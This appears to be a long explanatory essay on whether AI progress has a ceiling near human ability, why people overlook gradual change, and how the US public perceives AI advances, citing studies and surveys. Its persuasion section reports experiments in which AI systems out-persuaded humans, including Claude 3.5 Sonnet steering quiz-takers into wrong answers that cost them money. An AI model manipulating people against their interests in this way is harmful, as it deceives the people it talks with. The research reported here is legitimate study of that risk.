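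The algorithm has no practical effect, because it differs from exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The episode also weakens a common reason for believing that a problem is hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons, drafted two years earlier, to think that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. The first is that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method, though this is, in the list's words, "not mathematical evidence". Such failures are evidence about what people can find, and AI has now found a method that people missed.

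P versus NP was still unsolved in early December 2026. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not put a ceiling near human level, because it would concern the worst cases, which are hard for people too. People who draw a route by eye through a few dozen cities on a map usually come within about 10 per cent of the shortest, so a perfect answer is only slightly better. No person comes close with tens of thousands of cities, but in 2006 researchers used computers to find the shortest route through 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest. Fortnow asks in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) what P = NP would allow, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do.

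### The case that human level is an arbitrary point

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human intelligence is unlikely to be near the maximum. He reasoned that humans started a technological civilisation as soon as they had evolved just enough intelligence to do so. He also noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can be much larger.

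Game-playing programs fit Bostrom's argument. A chess program first beat a person in a tournament game in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 30 years later. Chess programs kept improving after that. In Go, similar progress took about two years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, after three days of learning only by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

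A program can be stronger than any human professional without being perfect. In 2023 an amateur beat one such Go program, KataGo, in 14 of 15 games by using a strategy that another program had discovered.

Games also suit machines unusually well, because a program can easily play millions of them and the winner is always clear. Mathematics has some of the same advantages, and AI has gone beyond what people had managed there too. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, though Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it received. Neither field shows what would happen in work where feedback is slow or the right answer depends on chance.

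### The case that human level is often close to the limit

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence can't be separated from its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long on the sea floor. People alive 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but could do far less, because most of what an individual can achieve comes from language, books, tools and other people. Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have achievements to match. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

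This is a good argument against expecting an intelligent but isolated machine to work everything out. It is weaker against current AI, which learns from much of what people have written, can use their tools and can run as thousands of cooperating copies. The mathematical results also weaken the argument. Mathematicians had access to the same published work for decades and hadn't solved those problems, so a better solver made a large difference even though its surroundings hadn't changed. But mathematics depends less on its surroundings than medicine or politics does.

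Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, made a narrower claim. The two computer scientists accept that machines can far outperform people at chess, but think few practical tasks are like chess. They argue that in many other tasks, much of the error comes from chance, and trained people already perform close to the best possible level. Narayanan gave medicine and writing as examples in an interview with EFF, a digital rights group. He said doctors are held back mainly by how little medical research has discovered, not by slow thinking. He also said it isn't clear what it would mean to write much better than the best writers, since no "magic piece of text" could make people believe something they never wanted to believe.

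Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that progress will stop. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later companion piece, says many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expected that AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "the task of persuading people to act against their own self-interest". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argued that events had already falsified these predictions or soon would.

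### Testing the prediction about persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

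| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place.

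The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

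In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

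These results show that AI can beat trained people at persuasion by text, but they don't meet the terms of the prediction. Changing one's view on a policy is not an act. Giving to charity costs the donor money, but few people would say that someone who gives 20 pence to help children has acted against their own interest in the way that makes people worry about manipulation. The human persuaders also worked alone and typed every reply. A team with a library of prepared facts might have kept up better, since AI's lead appears to have come from volume.

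An earlier experiment came closer to the terms of the prediction about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to influence them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human persuaders at talking people into wrong answers, which cost them money. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the quiz-takers believed they were serving their own interest. The prediction is therefore still untested as written, though the general idea behind it looks less plausible than it did in 2025.

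### Testing the prediction about forecasting

AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but isn't clearly ahead. The newest comparison is *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually, down from nine in Metaculus's spring tournament.

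The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected their predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions meant to require judgement, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered by little more than looking up data. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but the objection matters here because the prediction was about geopolitics and both tests also cover many other subjects.

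Others describe the change more strongly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that its skill at conditional ones, such as how likely a market crash is if one party wins, hasn't yet been tested. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't.

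Parity is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if people were already near the limit. It is also what anyone would see for a short time if AI were on its way past them. The mathematics of scoring makes the two hard to tell apart. Suppose an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster gives it a probability q. On the Brier score, a common measure of error, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

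Only the second part depends on skill. If the true probability is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent has an average penalty of 0.22. Two forecasters of quite different skill can therefore get similar scores, and telling them apart takes many questions. The first part isn't entirely fixed, though, because someone who gathers better information may find that an event that seemed 70 per cent likely is nearly certain.

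Further tournaments should help show whether forecasting ability has a limit near human level. If AI systems keep improving at other work but stay level with the professionals for several years, that would be good evidence that it does. Even with such a limit, AI could answer in minutes a question that Alexander says would take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

Whether AI progress has "no clear ceiling" therefore depends on the task. The claim is false for draughts, but it fairly describes the evidence so far on the length of software job that an AI can finish alone. People don't agree on what the best possible performance would be for work such as governing a city, so nobody can say how far above human ability it lies.

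## Do people overlook changes that come gradually?

People overlook some gradual changes, but the boiling frog story, the usual illustration, is poor evidence of this. In the story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, while a frog in cool water that warms slowly doesn't notice the danger and dies.

### The boiling frog

The boiling-frog story has some basis in nineteenth-century experiments, though their results conflicted. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs in water from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog without a brain stayed where it was, but an intact frog tried to escape when the water reached 25 °C. Later experimenters heated the water much more slowly. Heinzmann reported in 1872 that a normal frog did not try to leave water that warmed from about 21 to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes. In 1875 Carl Fratscher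 described two frogs that stayed in slowly warming water for more than two hours, until they stopped breathing at about 37 °C. When Fratscher turned up the flame in another trial, the frog became agitated and tried to get out.

Modern biologists reject the story. A frog dropped into boiling water would die. The zoologist Victor Hutchison explained in 2002 that frogs in water warming by about 1 °C a minute become increasingly active and jump out if they can. In a more recent Brazilian experiment, all 15 normally hydrated bullfrogs left a warming container, but eight of 15 severely dehydrated frogs stayed and died. The hydrated frogs left at about the same body temperature however fast the researchers heated the container. The container was dry, and even the slowest heating was faster than Fratscher's, so the experiment doesn't directly refute the old result.

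Whichever account of frogs is right, it doesn't settle whether people overlook gradual changes. People have thermometers, written records and neighbours, so they can learn about changes they can't feel. But they also rely on memory and expectation, which can mislead them. They may compare the present with a recent past that had already changed, mistake a slow trend for random variation, expect accelerating growth to continue at a constant rate, or change their idea of what counts as a problem.

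### Forgetting what used to be normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome," in which scientists in his field tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measure losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as normal, so each generation saw only the part of the decline that happened during its own careers.

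Pauly proposed the idea without measuring it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how fast such a baseline moves for the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned the weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and time of year.

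People posted more about the weather when cold weather was unusually cold and when hot, humid weather was unusually hot. But the effect faded where the same unusual temperatures recurred year after year. In cold weather, temperatures 3 °C below the old average no longer led to extra posts once a county had had them for more than five years in a row. The researchers concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and that the most recent of those years matter most.

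This kind of moving baseline can hide a very large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.05 °C every year and its residents compare each year with the average temperature from two to eight years earlier. After 80 years the town is 4 °C warmer, but the latest year is still only 0.25 °C above that average, a difference that ordinary variation easily hides. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future, about a quarter of the years this century seemed cooler than expected.

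To test whether interest had faded because people no longer minded the temperatures, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure. The researchers therefore had no sign that people had adapted.

This is good evidence about what people discuss, but weaker evidence about what they notice. People may stop posting about hot summers because everyone they know has already noticed them. The study also compared places with different histories rather than following the same people for years. Moore and colleagues add that their results cover only average temperatures, and that people may get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily.

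### Mistaking a trend for random variation

How information is presented also affects how large a change seems. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the trend over time equally strong in both kinds of graph.

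Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 for those who saw the lake record and 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. People who saw only the lake record even perceived a greater change in temperature than people who saw the temperatures. A smaller experiment with records from five real lakes gave averages of 7.8 and 6.7.

The researchers suspected that a yes-or-no record makes a gradual trend look sudden. In another experiment, they asked 398 people whether the data contained a point that departed markedly from the usual pattern. Although every trend was steady, 73 per cent of those who saw lake records reported such a point, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. People who reported one also rated the effect of climate change higher.

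Liu and colleagues compared these answers with a statistical model that looks for the date of a sudden change. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(change in year i | data) ∝ P(data | change in year i) × P(change in year i)

The model starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the year of the change, then gives more weight to years that would explain the data well. It tended to settle on a few years when given lake records, but spread the probability more evenly when given temperatures, because a small rise could be normal variation between winters. When the researchers set the model to assume that temperatures varied less than they really did, it became more sensitive to small changes. The model didn't allow for gradual change, so it can't show what a perfect observer would have believed. But it does show why someone used to variable weather might dismiss a slow trend.

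The people who saw temperatures were still far from indifferent, giving an average rating of 6.6. In another experiment, even temperature graphs raised ratings compared with no climate information. The study therefore shows that people react less strongly to a trend when it is presented gradually, not that they fail to see it. The stronger reaction to the lake records also came partly from a mistake, since many people saw a sudden shift that wasn't there. Some of it may have come from the thought of losing the skating. When the researchers relabelled the lake records as winters above or below 29 °F, the wording made a difference only when the trend was unclear.

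### Expecting exponential growth to be linear

People are usually good at extending a straight line but find exponential growth much harder to extend. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they continued linear trends precisely and with little bias.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people underestimate exponential growth in a 1975 experiment where participants had to predict how an exponential series would continue. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 paper by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives an example of such a series, in which an index rises from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in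 1975. Readers have to predict its value in 1980.

Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe people's answers by assuming that people multiplied by a constant factor that was much too small. If the true factor is e^b, people behave as if it were about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. In the example, b is 1, so the index grows about 2.72-fold each year. With β at 0.2, a person would expect it to grow only 1.22-fold. The table compares the true values with that prediction and with a straight line that adds 93, the last increase, each year.

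| Year | True value | Adding 93 each year | Multiplying by 1.22 each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 1976 | 403 | 241 | 181 |
| 1977 | 1,097 | 334 | 221 |
| 1978 | 2,981 | 427 | 270 |
| 1979 | 8,103 | 520 | 329 |
| 1980 | 22,026 | 613 | 402 |

Both predictions for 1980 are less than 3 per cent of the true value. Showing people more of the earlier values doesn't improve their predictions, according to the title of the paper on extrapolation.

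In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, for a study called *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. The estimates rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. In two further experiments, a short lesson in the arithmetic of exponential growth reduced this bias and increased support for social distancing.

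Underestimating future growth can be sensible, since most things that grow exponentially eventually slow down. But that does not explain the coronavirus result, because the participants were estimating past numbers. A simpler explanation is that people find the multiplication hard. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a pandemic-era experiment with 122 people, supports this. Participants made large underestimates when graphs had an ordinary scale, but nearly correct predictions when they had a logarithmic one, on which exponential growth is a straight line.

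In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that people tend to expect linear change, so society and policymakers risk underestimating how quickly AI will advance. They calculate that if AI capability doubles every seven months, systems will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. This calculation uses the length of the tasks AI can complete as a measure of capability, and Lewis's argument about scales gives good reason to doubt that measure. The experiments on exponential growth used index numbers and infections, so it is only a reasonable hypothesis that their findings apply to AI.

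Unlike the boiling frog story, exponential growth bias concerns changes that may start slowly but soon become very fast. People with this bias may see every step clearly and still be unprepared for the next one.

### Seeing more threats as threats become rarer

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people's standard for what counts as a threat can fall, which would not happen if people simply grew numb to whatever they saw often. In one of their seven studies, 48 students saw 800 computer-generated faces for half a second each and judged whether each person was a threat. Other people had already rated the faces, which ranged from very threatening to not very threatening.

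In the first 200 trials, half of the faces came from the more threatening part of the range. This share stayed the same for one group of students, but for the other it fell in steps to 6 per cent after 350 trials. As threatening faces became rare, the second group began to identify faces as threats that they had earlier judged harmless. The first group's judgements did not change.

The researchers found the same pattern when students judged whether dots were blue or purple and when they decided whether to approve research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the dot studies, the effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common. It also persisted when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent.

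These results complicate the idea that gradual change makes people numb, because people can stay alarmed while the danger shrinks. Residents of a city where violent crime had halved might feel no safer if they began to worry about incidents they would once have ignored.

The effect also works in the other direction. When Levari and colleagues increased the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 per cent, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. The same explanation covers both results, even though this one looks like numbness. People judge each case against others they have recently seen, so mild cases stop standing out when a problem is spreading and stand out more when it is shrinking. The evidence for the spreading case is thin, however, since it comes from 22 students looking at coloured dots.

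The results were also the same whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once. The studies are therefore about how common something is, and don't show that people are especially bad at noticing slow change.

The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that the opposite usually happens in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. When targets are rare, people become more cautious about calling something a target and miss more of the real ones. A baggage screener who almost never sees a weapon may therefore overlook one, while the students in the study of faces saw threats where they had seen none before.

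### When getting used to something is reasonable

Much adaptation is harmless or useful. A person who moves next to a railway and stops noticing the trains after a month can pay attention to other things. Changing standards can be useful too. Daniel Gilbert, who worked on the study of threatening faces, gave Big Think the example of a hospital emergency room. A patient with a broken arm should be treated promptly on a quiet day, but has to wait when the room is full of people with gunshot wounds.

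When people stop remarking on something, an observer therefore can't call that a mistake without knowing whether it still harms them. The Twitter study is unusual because it tried to measure the harm. But the mood of social media posts is a narrow measure that would miss, for example, a slow rise in heart disease.

Another weakness of the laboratory studies is that they are very short. Participants in the lake experiments saw 80 years of data at once and needed about two minutes. Someone who lives through those 80 years sees one winter at a time, with months in between to forget the last one. But that person also has decades to read the news, talk to older relatives and hear from scientists. The experiments can't show whether the forgetting or the extra information matters more.

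People have responded to some slow harms. Smoking causes lung cancer decades after a person starts, yet the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022. Many studies have also found that people are more likely to say they believe in global warming when their local weather is unusually warm, though Moore and colleagues warn that this effect may fade as people get used to the heat.

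### What makes a gradual change easy to miss

People are most likely to miss a gradual change when they have no fixed point to compare it with. Memory is a poor substitute because it shifts with the change. Trying hard to be consistent may not help much either, since students failed to be consistent even when they could win money. A written record works better, because a temperature recorded in 1950 stays the same even if later decades are warmer.

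Random variation makes gradual change even harder to notice. Suppose winters in one place warm by 0.03 °C a year on average, but individual winters typically differ from the trend by 1 °C. Each decade would then average 0.3 °C warmer than the last, but chance alone typically makes two such averages differ by about 0.45 °C. Even a person who remembered 20 winters perfectly couldn't reliably detect the warming. Between two consecutive 30-year periods, the trend would raise the average by 0.9 °C, while chance would typically shift the difference by only about 0.26 °C, so the warming would be clear. But few people remember 60 winters, and a baseline of the past two to eight years is far too short. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which many Floridians could not detect how temperatures had risen over five years, and in which politics and personal beliefs affected people's sense of risk more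 than the actual change did.

Gradual change is also easier to miss when it crosses no visible threshold. People can more easily notice that a lake failed to freeze than that a winter was slightly warmer than the last. Thresholds can also help people estimate exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) found that people made smaller errors when the researchers described an epidemic by its doubling time and asked how long it would take to reach a certain size.

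The thinning of the ozone layer shows how quickly people can respond when these conditions are absent. Nobody could see or feel the loss, but British scientists had measured ozone above Halley station in Antarctica since the 1950s. In 1985 they reported that springtime ozone there had fallen by about a third, far more than it normally varied. Newspapers could call this a hole, which is easier to picture than a declining average. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible.

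## Has the public noticed how much AI has improved?

Most Americans know that AI is improving, and most think it is improving too quickly. But they are much less likely than people who work in AI to expect dramatic advances by 2030. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, which measure what people believe about AI but rarely measure whether those beliefs are correct.

### The argument that progress became invisible

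In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an early 2025 article for Time, Lovely argued that AI was still improving quickly, but at tasks most people never give it. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts on them. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 4.4 per cent to about 72 per cent in a year. Someone who used a chatbot for recipes and emails might well have seen it miscount the letters in "strawberry", but would have seen little of this improvement.

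Many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after OpenAI announced it, and some large newspapers ran headlines about a slowdown. Lovely feared that politicians and the public would be unprepared, because AI's obvious mistakes hide its less obvious abilities. The LessWrong essay on o3 raised the same concern.

Another version of the argument is that advances in AI now stand out less as events. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 was plainly new, and so was ChatGPT, which let anyone talk to a language model in November 2022. Companies now release new models almost every month, and the headlines look much alike, even when the newer model can do far more.

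AI companies also have models that the public can't use. Outsiders learn about these mainly from what the companies choose to publish, such as the "previously unreported data" in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted. The internal Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that at least some of these models are very capable, but outsiders can't tell how far ahead of the public models they are.

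This gap has little to do with gradual change, because people can't overlook steps they had no chance to see. The gap may even make change look less gradual. If a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, steady progress inside the company can look like a sudden jump to everyone else.

If Lovely is right, we should expect people to underrate AI's ability to do difficult work. If public opinion responds mostly to events, it should shift after a famous release and change little between releases.

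### What people think AI can do today

In a survey for Anthropic in November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans how well AI could perform 14 workplace tasks "today". Anthropic (2026) published the answers in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*. For research, 75 per cent rated AI as good as humans or better. The lowest figure was 44 per cent, for service and support.

Those ratings are fairly high, but they may count less against Lovely than they seem to. Although research sounds harder than customer service, many people may have taken "research" to mean looking things up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which searching for information was one of the most common uses of chatbots.

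*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the public with employees of Anthropic, which polled its own staff and published the study in October. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (roughly "A study of differing expectations of AI progress to 2030"), describes the method in detail. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026, and 1,334 Anthropic employees from all departments responded between 9 and 12 August.

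Both groups estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was only about what would be technically possible, regardless of whether employers would use AI that way.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but disagreed sharply about 2030 and about how much time AI was saving them.

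| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% say yes | 91% say yes |
| How much of your own work will AI be able to do by 2030? | 28% on average (people with jobs) | 75% on average |
| Will it be able to do at least 80% of your work by 2030? | 5% say yes (people with jobs) | Over half say yes |
| Does AI cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less? | 26% say yes (people who use AI at work) | 59% say yes |

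These answers suggest that people can see roughly what AI does now without seeing how fast it is changing. Someone can learn what AI does now by trying a chatbot or hearing from a friend who has. To judge the pace, they need to compare today's models with those of a year or two ago. Employees of an AI company do this all the time, but most other people have no reason to.

The public did expect AI to keep improving, however. Anthropic's economists used a model of the US economy to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4 per cent for the public, about twice the usual rate, and 17.1 per cent for the staff. These figures depend heavily on the model, and few respondents would have had a growth rate in mind.

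There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will advance quickly, although the researchers say that the employees' answers are not company forecasts. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out of the percentages, so the 39 per cent who expected a Nobel-level discovery were probably between 31 and 34 per cent of everyone asked. The employees did not have that option, though they could skip a question.

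Morning Consult's respondents had also chosen to join its online panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such polls from its comparison of surveys about AI because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited at random, 3 per cent did. Even an error of that size would leave most of the 52-point gap between the public and Anthropic's staff.

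People who agree with Anthropic's staff about what AI can do now may still be wrong. A direct test would be to ask people what a particular model can do and then give the model those tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) comes close to this. It uses about 19,000 examples of how well people expected a model to do on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. People's expectations followed consistent patterns, but the models' abilities often did not match them. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would have trusted them with.

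In a simpler test, *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People tended to be too confident in answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. Both studies used models that are now old, but the results show that people can overrate AI on a particular question, even if Lovely is right that they underrate it at expert work.

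### Awareness and worry since 2022

Pew Research Center has repeated two questions about AI often enough to show a trend. One is how much people have heard or read about AI. The other is whether its increased use in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures for concern and excitement come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

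| Survey | Heard "a lot" about AI | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 (February for "heard", June for the rest) | 48% | 52% | 9% |

Pew has used the same wording for the question about concern since December 2022. The November 2021 version described AI differently, and 37 per cent of respondents were then more concerned than excited. The question about awareness kept the same wording until 2026, when Pew dropped an opening sentence that explained what AI is, so the last figure in that column is less comparable with the others.

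Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. It then stayed between 50 and 52 per cent for three years, a variation small enough to be due to chance, while the longest time horizon grew more than a hundredfold. Opinion therefore shifted around the time of ChatGPT's release but hardly responded to the much larger improvement that followed.

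This is some of the best evidence for the argument about events, but the question measures concern only coarsely. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Answers to other questions did change. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. The share who had heard a lot about AI also rose by about 7 points a year until 2025, with no sudden jump.

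The early rise in concern may have had little to do with a better understanding of AI. In May 2023, Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023) found that Americans' self-reported knowledge of AI was "relatively unchanged" from two years earlier.

In February 2026, Pew asked its most direct question about progress: whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Of the 5,119 adults surveyed, 63 per cent said too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. These answers suggest that the public does not think AI has stalled, though some people may have been repeating what they had heard. Pew has published only one round of answers, so there is no trend to report.

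The same survey also gives Lovely some support. When Pew asked people what type of AI first came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI agents, the systems that do the long tasks METR measures. These answers suggest that most people still picture AI as something to talk to, though they may know about agents without thinking of them first.

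Use of AI has grown quickly too. Pew found that 18 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 34 per cent by early 2025. In February 2026, when Pew asked a slightly different question, 44 per cent said they used it. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) describes a survey of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States for the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The share of people who had ever used a system such as ChatGPT rose from 40 to 61 per cent in a year. NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025) reports that the share who had heard of at least one such tool rose from 78 to 90 per cent.

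Americans are uneasy about AI however pollsters ask about it. Roser compared five US surveys with randomly recruited samples, and in every one more people were negative than positive about AI. In September 2026 a Quinnipiac poll asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe this risk exists. That may be right, but people can say they are "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen without believing it strongly.

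Opinion in continental Europe is less settled. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, reports a nine-country survey in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent were neutral about AI's merits or answered "don't know". Americans may therefore be a poor guide to how closely people elsewhere follow AI.

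### Why insiders and the public expect different futures

The simplest explanation for the gap is that most people rarely see AI do anything difficult. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use by American workers as "widespread but shallow". Workers use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of the workers use it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years.

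At Anthropic, by contrast, AI agents were logging six times as many working hours as employees by August 2026, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). One salesperson used AI to build a business dashboard in three or four hours, a job that would once have taken engineers several days. Employees there see AI finish long jobs every day. An executive who says AI has had no noticeable effect on their firm may be right about that firm, but could still be surprised by what AI can do elsewhere.

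The Decoder reports that when Anthropic surveyed Claude users, their expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" regardless of experience, location or profession. This suggests that seeing more of AI isn't enough to raise people's expectations. But everyone surveyed had already chosen to use Claude, so the survey can't show how Claude users differ from people who never use AI.

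Gradual change could produce the same gap. People who assume straight-line growth would agree with Anthropic's staff about the present but expect much less by 2030, which is what the survey found. The survey can't distinguish this error from a lack of experience. But the example of Anthropic's staff counts against the idea that small steps make people less attentive to change. They use new versions of Claude constantly and get them before the public does, so they probably see the smallest steps, yet they expect the most change. They also have benchmark scores and their own old projects as a fixed record for comparison.

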